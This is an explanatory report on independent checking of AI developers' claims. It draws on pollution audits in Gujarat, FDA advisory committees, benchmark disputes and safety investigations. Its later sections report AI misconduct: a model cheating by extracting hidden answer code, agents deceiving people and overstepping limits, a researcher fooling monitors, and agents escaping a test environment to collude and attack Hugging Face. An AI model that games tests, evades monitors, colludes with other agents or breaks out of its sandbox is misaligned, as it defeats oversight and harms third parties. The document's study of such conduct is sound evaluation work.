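The new rules thus cut false reports of compliance by about 81 percent. The old reports were especially inaccurate on particles in chimney gas. Auditors put 93 percent of plants within the limit for particles, but the colleges found 59 percent over it. The auditors put 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where an invented reading looks plausible and attracts little attention.

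Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. This suggests that the rules changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones. The evidence is weaker when the comparison includes only readings that the colleges repeated, because there were too few of those readings for a firm conclusion.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and capping the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves the average reduction. Water pollution fell, but air pollution did not clearly change, and neither did the share of readings within the legal limit. Honest reports probably led plants to clean up mainly where they had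 reason to fear a penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 percent of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of those against plants just above it.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The study introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and re-checks together, so it cannot show the separate effect of stopping companies from paying their own auditors. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee but no re-checks could keep the extra money without doing better audits. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with re-checks.

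The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other new rules, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules had been falling, and it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. This comparison is over time and not randomised, so something else could have changed at the same moment. Re-checks may also matter on their own, since auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after a college had recently re-checked one of their plants.

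J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015. The study's four authors belong to J-PAL, a research network. The experiment lasted only two years, and its authors warned that the results could fade if auditors and re-checkers began to collude.

### Other auditors who depend on their clients

Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which someone other than the audited company hires the auditor, but credit ratings offer a comparison. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and some charge the borrower while others charge investors. In a 2011 study that Duflo and colleagues summarise, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by one agency of each kind. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, a pattern that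 differences in the agencies' methods alone would not easily explain.

In another 2011 study that they cite, Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency. The internal monitoring team judged packages of debt known as CDOs more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. This points to commercial pressure, since both teams worked for the same employer.

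There is no equally clean test for audits of company accounts. After a series of accounting scandals, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to oversee auditors, with the power to investigate and fine them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it, and companies continued to hire their own. A reasonable argument against frequent changes is that an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues accept this and suggest that complicated businesses might need assignments longer than a year. AI evaluators would probably need longer assignments too, because they have to learn a company's internal tools before they can test much.

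### From chimneys to AI models

The conflict of interest in Gujarat also arises in AI whenever a developer chooses its evaluator. An evaluator that takes no fee may still depend on the developer for early access to the next model, which gives it a reason to judge the current one leniently. Funding rules in current AI proposals would therefore address only part of the conflict. Assigning evaluators at random would address more of it, but this requires a pool of qualified firms. Forty-two audit firms worked at the Gujarat plants in the first year, and far fewer organisations can test a frontier model.

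The re-checks are harder to copy. In Gujarat, an engineering college could test the same chimney with the same kind of instrument a few days later. Many capability claims can be re-checked in a similar way, since a second team can run the same benchmark with the same harness and compare scores. Agreement between testers is much weaker evidence for a safety claim, because both the evaluator and the re-checker could miss the same serious jailbreak. The Gujarat formula would then give the evaluator a perfect score of zero and the full bonus.

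Planting flaws in an AI system would give the re-checker a known answer to check against. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that makes a similar proposal for auditors in general. An employer would secretly change whatever an agent is supposed to monitor and see whether the agent reports the change. In Gujarat, pollution already varied enough for ordinary re-checks to test auditors in this way.

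### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The FDA decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. It can first seek nonbinding advice from a committee made up mostly of outside medical and scientific experts, who meet in public and usually vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined all 409 meetings of the agency's committees on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. At 219 of these meetings, members voted on whether to approve a new drug. They voted yes at 149, voted no at 66 and tied at four.

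| When the researchers checked | Approved after a yes vote | Not approved after a no vote | Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) | 22 of 30 |
| 30 November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) | 5 of 25 |

The lower row leaves out eight votes because the committee later voted again on the same drug. The last column is calculated from the other two.

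The table helps to explain why two studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is stricter than its advisers. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) covers 376 meetings on drugs and other medical products from 2008 to 2015. It found that the FDA departed from the advice 22 percent of the time, and was stricter than its advisers in three-quarters of those cases. Daval and colleagues concluded that the agency was more likely to favour approval. But the earlier study followed each case for only a year, and Daval's figures after one year are nearly the same, with the FDA stricter in 73 percent of disagreements. By late 2022, most of the drugs that received a yes vote had reached the market, as had a third of those that received a no vote.

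Many of those later approvals did not overrule the advisers. Among approved drugs, the median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote, long enough for new evidence to emerge. In other cases the FDA did reject the advice. It approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after a nearly unanimous vote against it. Advisers also voted to delay decisions on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib until trial results arrived, but the FDA approved both without waiting.

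The FDA and its advisory committees agreed on 88 percent of new drugs. Because both favour most drugs, at the approval rates in the lower row they would have agreed about 62 percent of the time even if they had ignored each other. The advisers may have persuaded the agency, but Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may instead have predicted its decision, or that the agency may have organised the committees to favour the decision it wanted.

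The FDA also decides whether to ask for advice. Its committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. Of the 26 drugs approved after a committee first voted no, only six went back to a committee for a second vote. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, interprets this as a way to gain public legitimacy from committees while avoiding scrutiny of controversial reversals. The counts cannot establish that motive, and the FDA may also hold fewer meetings because they take a lot of time and effort to prepare.

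An AI referee that could act only when a ministry invited it would have the same weakness. The American Physical Society avoided this by starting its own study of laser weapons, although it still needed the Pentagon's help to get the facts. The FDA's figures are a generous guide for AI, because a drug company must submit its evidence and wait for permission, so advisers can vote on a pending decision. Frontier developers have generally been able to release a model without such permission, so there may be no official waiting for a referee's answer. Even 74 days is a long time in this industry, since Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards within about three weeks.

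### Advisers with ties to the company

FDA advisers often have financial ties to drug companies. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Pham-Kanter studied 1,379 committee members who voted at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She estimated how different ties changed the odds of a vote for the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review. The last column converts her estimates into probabilities, assuming a member with no ties had a 50 percent chance of supporting the sponsor.

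| Member's ties | Odds compared with a member who has none | Illustrative chance of supporting the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times | 54% |
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 times | 60% |
| On advisory boards for the sponsor only | 4.97 times | 83% |

Chance could easily explain the small difference for members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. The other two differences are statistically significant. But companies may invite doctors who already like their drugs onto their advisory boards, so the study does not prove that money changed anyone's mind. In either case, the votes of a committee trying to reach a fair verdict would lean the same way.

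*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, found mixed evidence that financial ties affected committee members' votes. The pattern was much more consistent among members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of speaking in a drug's favour. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was no more likely to depart from a committee's advice when the committee's members had conflicts of interest.

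According to the GAO, the FDA also does not publish how it decides whether a member has a financial conflict. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, write that the agency has given less attention to the members who represent patients and consumers, some of whom are active in groups that drug companies fund. A panel on AI could have the same problem if it included campaigners whose organisations take money from developers.

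Pham-Kanter's results suggest that an adviser who works for several rival developers may be less biased than one who works for a single developer. This is plausible when the rivals want different answers, for instance about whose model is better at finding software flaws, but less so when they want the same answer. A rule that forced a recall after one narrow jailbreak would have hurt every frontier developer, so an expert with ties to all of them would hardly have been neutral about it.

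### Surveys of trust

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent survey of trust in scientists. It covered 71,922 people, who answered online between November 2022 and August 2023. Respondents first read a definition of scientists as "people who study nature, medicine, physics, economics, history, and psychology, among other things". They then answered 12 questions about scientists' competence, honesty, good intentions and openness on five-point scales, such as "very unqualified" to "very qualified".

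The average trust score was 3.62 out of 5, and no country had low trust overall. People were surer of scientists' ability than of their character. Seventy-eight percent thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57 percent thought most were honest, 56 percent thought most cared about people's well-being, and 42 percent thought they paid attention to other people's views. Most of the rest chose the middle of the scale, and 11 percent called scientists dishonest. If the same pattern held for an AI referee, it would be easier to convince people that its members were competent than that they would listen to both sides.

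Only 21 percent disagreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy. In most countries, political views were not clearly linked to trust in scientists, but in the United States conservatives trusted scientists less than liberals did. A small distrustful group can matter a great deal if it includes people in power. In the Fable dispute, for example, the average American's opinion of scientists would not have helped the expert the administration dismissed.

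The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the survey. People without internet access could not take part, and respondents in India, Nigeria and several other countries had to answer in English or French, so the samples there were probably more educated than the general population. The researchers also could not confirm that people in different countries used the scales in the same way, so small differences between countries are unreliable.

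These answers are weak evidence about AI, because the survey was about scientists in general, not those who work for AI developers. A poll about who should test AI would be more useful to a referee if it named the candidates, such as developers, government institutes and learned societies, and said who would pay each of them. Most people will probably say yes if asked whether "independent experts" should test AI, because the phrase assumes that the experts are independent. Asking whether people would accept a body's verdict if it went against what they already believed would be more revealing, but their answers might not predict how they would behave in a real dispute.

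### Being trusted and being right

Before the reform in Gujarat, the regulator hardly used the audit reports because it did not believe them, and the re-checks showed that it was right not to. A campaign to build trust in the auditors would have made matters worse, because officials would have relied on false readings. Cologna and colleagues also warn that trust in scientists is not always deserved, and mention unethical experiments on non-white people as a reason some groups trust scientists less. In the AD-X2 case, by contrast, the Bureau of Standards' tests were correct, but many people rejected them.

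The FDA figures measure how often the agency acts as its advisers recommend. A committee that always guessed what the agency wanted would agree with it every time, even if its judgement were poor. To find out whether the advisers were right, researchers would have to check whether later trials confirmed each drug's benefits and risks. This is sometimes possible even after a vote against the drug, because the company may run more trials.

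Checking a referee of AI claims in the same way would be harder. Researchers would need the version of the model that the referee had examined, along with its safeguards. If nobody had kept a working copy, they could only test its replacement.

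## Capability claims tested in public

In 2025 and 2026, outside bodies tested AI developers' capability claims on puzzles, programming and mathematics. Most of the arguments that followed were about how to run a test and what to count as a success.

### Astra and the ARC-AGI-3 games

In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its new model on 3 September 2026, OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates" the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a score of 99.9 percent. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, and a model saturates it by scoring so near the maximum that the test can no longer separate good models from better ones. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI-3, ran its own tests of Astra and published two scores the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

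ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, guess the aim and work out the rules. People can solve all of them, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number people normally need, which ARC Prize measured by testing about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on unpublished games so that developers cannot train on them.

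Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls, among other things, what the model remembers from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long.

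| Reasoning effort | Score on Standard harness | Score on Provider Adapter | Cost on Standard harness (nearest $100) | Cost on Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
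| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With its memory intact, Astra scored higher at the lowest reasoning setting than at the highest setting on the Standard harness, and it cost less. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so chance may explain some oddities, such as the Standard score being lower with a little reasoning than with none.

OpenAI had objected to the official harness in July. When the benchmark launched in March, ARC Prize had kept harnesses built for a particular kind of task off its official leaderboard and put them on a separate, unverified list (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, then scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI's researchers showed in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed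 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game afresh every turn. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He would still bar any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but would allow general settings that every customer can use, provided the tester reports them and their cost. Good evidence supports this distinction. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness and scored 97.1 percent on a game the harness's designers knew, but zero on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's memory settings contain no knowledge of any game. However, as Chollet also mentioned, they mean that different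 companies' models no longer take quite the same test.

Both of Astra's scores are therefore correct. The 99.9 percent score supports OpenAI's claim if "Astra" means the model plus memory features that customers can also switch on. The 62.7 percent score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. It also weakens any claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, and said it was not claiming that Astra is an AGI.

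OpenAI's announcement included a misleading comparison between Astra and Sol. Its table put Astra's 99.9 percent, scored on OpenAI's own harness, beside Sol's 7.8 percent, scored on the Standard harness. A footnote disclosed which harness Astra had used, but not that Sol had used a different one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7 against 7.8 percent, which is still an enormous improvement, and acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage had repeated the mismatched figures. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 percent to clearing every level when it used a harness from Nvidia. Readers therefore can't infer much about a model from a near-perfect score unless they know which harness it used.

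### Scores that only the developer can check

Several other figures in the Astra announcement changed within hours of its publication. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. A draft for journalists had given Astra 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and the change from that score has an innocent explanation. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6 percent at maximum effort and 99.9 percent at high effort, and OpenAI's stated policy was to print the best score at any effort.

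The rate at which Astra made things up is harder to interpret. OpenAI first reported 4.2 percent, then 2 percent, then 4.2 percent again. It told Forlini that most tests vary by a few percentage points from run to run and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. That may be true, but nobody outside the company can tell which figure is right, because the test is internal. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked for an explanation in the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, but found that it did not even give the number of questions.

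Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores moved just before a launch, when the model's settings are often still changing. He wanted companies to say what had changed whenever they revised a score. A one-sentence explanation would have cleared up the ARC-AGI-3 figure, but it would have helped less with the internal test, which outsiders still could not repeat.

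### METR's time horizon and a model that cheated

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, measures how long a task an AI system can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50 percent time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its more than 100 tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI system then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

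P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour time horizon does not mean that a system works for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person can do in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score.

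In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts.

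| How METR counted cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

None of these rules is satisfactory. A model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting the attempts as successes credits it with skills it may lack. Discarding them left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. If Sol had not cheated, some of those attempts would probably have succeeded and others failed, which would put its horizon between 11.3 and 270 hours, or from less than two working days to nearly seven working weeks.

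The right way to score a cheating attempt also depends on the claim being tested. A customer who wants working software has good reason to count it as a failure. Someone worried about what Sol could do if it tried needs to know whether it could have solved the task honestly, and these runs do not show that. Finding a flaw in the test is also a skill, which is worrying in a model that is good at breaking into computers.

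METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and it considers its tasks unreliable above 16 hours. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. With no robust measurement of its own, METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but it was not fully independent of the developer.

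OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement. METR says both sides understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that METR did not change any conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

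### FrontierMath and access to the answers

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25 percent on it, while earlier models had scored less than 2 percent. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that OpenAI's contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing this before o3's unveiling. An Epoch contractor complained that mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark without knowing about OpenAI's involvement.

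Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and their solutions, but said the company had agreed verbally not to use them for training. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the o3 presentation "manipulative and disgraceful" and demanded to know whether OpenAI had trained on the problems directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not answered when Meyer wrote.

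A verbal promise was poor protection, as the Bureau of Standards had learned when Jess Ritchie disputed what he and the Bureau had agreed about testing AD-X2. Even a company that keeps such a promise can use the problems to choose between versions of a model. Epoch's better safeguard was a set of problems OpenAI had never seen. A much higher score on the problems a developer had seen than on equally hard unseen ones would be evidence of an unfair advantage.

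Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10 percent. The result showed customers that the product they could buy was unlikely to match OpenAI's earlier demonstration under ordinary conditions. It did not prove that OpenAI's earlier figure was false, because the released model was not the one demonstrated, OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better harness, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

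In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of the problem set, which addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems and left 43 in Tier 4, the hardest part. Errors in an answer key limit the score a model can earn by solving the problems, because some correct answers are marked wrong. A near-perfect score is therefore better evidence of ability on the corrected set. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent on the new Tier 4.

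With so few problems, a difference of just a few answers changes the percentage a lot. On launch day, OpenAI's figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8 percent to 78 percent, and it was 83 percent when Forlini wrote the next day. These figures all fit a test of 41 problems, which suggests that OpenAI left out two of the 43. If so, the fall of almost ten points was a difference of four problems, and Astra missed one problem.

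### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

OpenAI has also examined the tests that others use to judge its models. SWE-bench is a collection of real bug reports from public software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code changes pass automatic tests. In 2024 OpenAI paid software developers to review the problems, and worked with the benchmark's creators to publish 500 of the better ones as SWE-bench Verified. For more than a year AI companies cited their scores on this set as a leading measure of programming ability.

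In February 2026 OpenAI reported on a second audit, of 138 problems that its models often failed. It found that at least 59.4 percent of them, about 82 problems or one in six of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

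OpenAI had an obvious interest in this finding, because a faulty problem excuses a model's failure to solve it. The company also chose problems that models had failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict but not tests that are too lenient. An outside auditor would have needed to sample problems that models passed as well. But OpenAI's evidence of contamination went against its interest, because it cast doubt on high scores, including those of OpenAI's own models.

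Outsiders could check OpenAI's complaint themselves, because the problems and their tests are public and any competent programmer can see whether a test rejects a correct solution. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. OpenAI's objection to the ARC-AGI-3 harness was just as self-interested, but Chollet largely conceded it. Developers know their own models' failures better than anyone, so a referee should listen to their complaints about a test and then judge independently whether the complaints are right.

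### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof is an unusual capability claim because the evidence comes with it. When OpenAI launched Astra, it published proofs of two results about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240. OpenAI says Astra helped lower it to 186. A number theorist can check the argument without using Astra.

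Checking becomes harder when there are hundreds of proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a program can check every step. The same model was also the basis for OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless there is a bug in the small program that checks it. Readers can confirm the result without trusting the author or repeating the search that produced the proof. This avoids the experimenter's regress that Harry Collins described, in which readers must first decide whether the person who obtained a result was competent.

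Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the English one in the manuscript. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 minus 5 is 0 because there are no negative numbers. A careless translation can therefore turn a hard theorem into an easy one. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other can also be proved, but it is useless to mathematicians. People therefore have to read the definitions and the final statement, though they can skip most of the steps between. They must also judge whether the result is new and important, and how much of the work the AI system did.

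OpenAI acknowledged that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Specialists have to check those results by reading them, which can take months for one long argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving the most famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, but only after the solution has been published, two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it, so a proof announced in September 2026 could not win the prize before the autumn of 2028. The manuscripts with Lean proofs were much closer to being settled when OpenAI released them, but only to the extent that their formal statements accurately expressed the claimed results.

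Competitions offer a quicker form of human refereeing. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six new problems each year, worth seven points each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of their AI systems had scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal that year. The Olympiad's coordinators had marked Google DeepMind's answers by the same standards as students' answers, while OpenAI had asked three former medallists to mark its answers.

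OpenAI published its solutions, so mathematicians could see that the proofs were sound. But losing a single point for an incomplete step would have meant silver instead of gold, and only the organisers could apply their marking scheme with authority. Google DeepMind's score was therefore better supported than OpenAI's, even though the two scores were the same. Even the organisers said that they could not confirm how much computing power an AI system had used or whether a person had helped it.

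### What lets a referee settle a claim

Formal checking gives the firmest verdicts, but only on claims that someone can state in formal language. For most other abilities, a referee needs tests that the developer has not seen, such as Epoch's hold-out problems and ARC Prize's private games. Even private tests become less reliable over time, because a referee usually has to send the questions to the developer's computers to run the model. ARC Prize forbids companies from keeping the data, but it admits that some may leak anyway and plans to replace the benchmark about once a year. Sol also got at METR's hidden answers during the test itself.

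The parties also need to agree on the rules before they see the result. ARC Prize had accepted the case for general memory settings about a month before Astra's launch, so nobody could fairly accuse it of inventing an excuse for Astra. It also published both scores, so readers could choose the one relevant to their question. It has been less careful about its $10,000 cap on the cost of any run on the private games, which every Astra run in its table exceeded. The cap is meant to control spending, and there is no sign that breaking it favoured OpenAI, but a referee that ignores its own rules makes it easy for losing parties to complain.

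METR's trouble with Sol shows that setting a rule in advance is not enough. METR counted cheating as failure, as it had decided beforehand, but the model cheated so often that the result no longer measured what METR wanted to measure. METR published all three results and declined to choose among them, which was its best course. A body under pressure to give a single number might have reported 11.3 hours and left out the rest.

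Funding is a weaker guide to whether a verdict can be trusted when outsiders can repeat the test. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but it publishes the donors' names, excludes staff with a personal interest in a company from decisions about it, and has three academics review its methods. Its Astra scores are credible mainly because it publishes its testing software and recordings of the games, so others can look for mistakes. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath did more damage to trust because the problems were secret and readers had to rely on Epoch's account of who had seen them.

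These methods work best on tasks with a clear right answer, and AI developers increasingly make claims about work that has none. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No program can check whether a research idea is useful, so METR had to ask its own researchers, and anyone who doubts the result has to decide whether to trust them.

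## Safety claims tested from inside the companies

A developer's safety claims often depend on unreleased models, internal records and how its staff respond to problems. Outsiders can check such claims only if the company gives them inside access to its non-public models, data, records and staff. In 2026 several frontier developers gave this access to METR, the nonprofit that had measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR has produced much of the public evidence on what outsiders find with such access.

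METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for this work but accepts free use of the companies' models. It lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the model's developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which anyone can download, so METR did not need the developers' consent.

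### METR's study of four companies

In February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, under agreements that its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped negotiate. It published the results in May as its first Frontier Risk Report. METR wanted to know whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools, could start a "rogue deployment" inside the company that runs them. METR uses this term for a set of agents that operate without human knowledge or permission.

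According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. The report also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

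METR judged the agents' ability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own information about how they use agents. It collected incidents to judge their motives, including some that companies had reported to it privately. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

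In the most unusual part of the study, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks and played a misbehaving AI to test the company's monitoring software. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but METR thinks the monitors would have caught this almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models have to reason in written text to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for these models to disable or fool the monitors.

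The researcher's success proved that the monitors had gaps. The reassuring half of the conclusion is weaker, because it holds only while a company reads its models' reasoning and that reasoning shows what the models are doing. METR relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained models to make their reasoning look readable.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed safety arguments that Anthropic wrote itself. In a report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material, and METR (2026) concluded in May: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was judging Anthropic's argument, so the risk could still have been as low as Anthropic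 thought.

The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was narrower. It assessed only the section of the company's August report on misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers did not change their conclusions after the company commented.

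### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Forlini (2026), OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until a week later. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and announced on 29 July that it was working with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report and the two nonprofits published a 91-page one, so outsiders could compare the developer's account with that of independent investigators.

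In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe an investigation they carried out over a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation would cover and agreed seven questions with the investigators, including one that OpenAI had added. The investigators' main evidence was messages between agents and transcripts of the agents' work. A transcript records an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts.

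The two organisations had planned a single visit of two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, and each visit changed their findings.

| Visit | Transcripts available by the end | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 285 | Too uncertain about the data to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity, which OpenAI later put at roughly 30% |
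| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity |

To check the final set, the investigators picked 100 random messages and traced 99 of them to the agents that wrote them in their transcripts. With one miss in 100, the true share of traceable messages could be about 95 percent, which is still far better than they had at the start of the month.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined to help the group cheat on the test. At most six considered warning a human, and none did.

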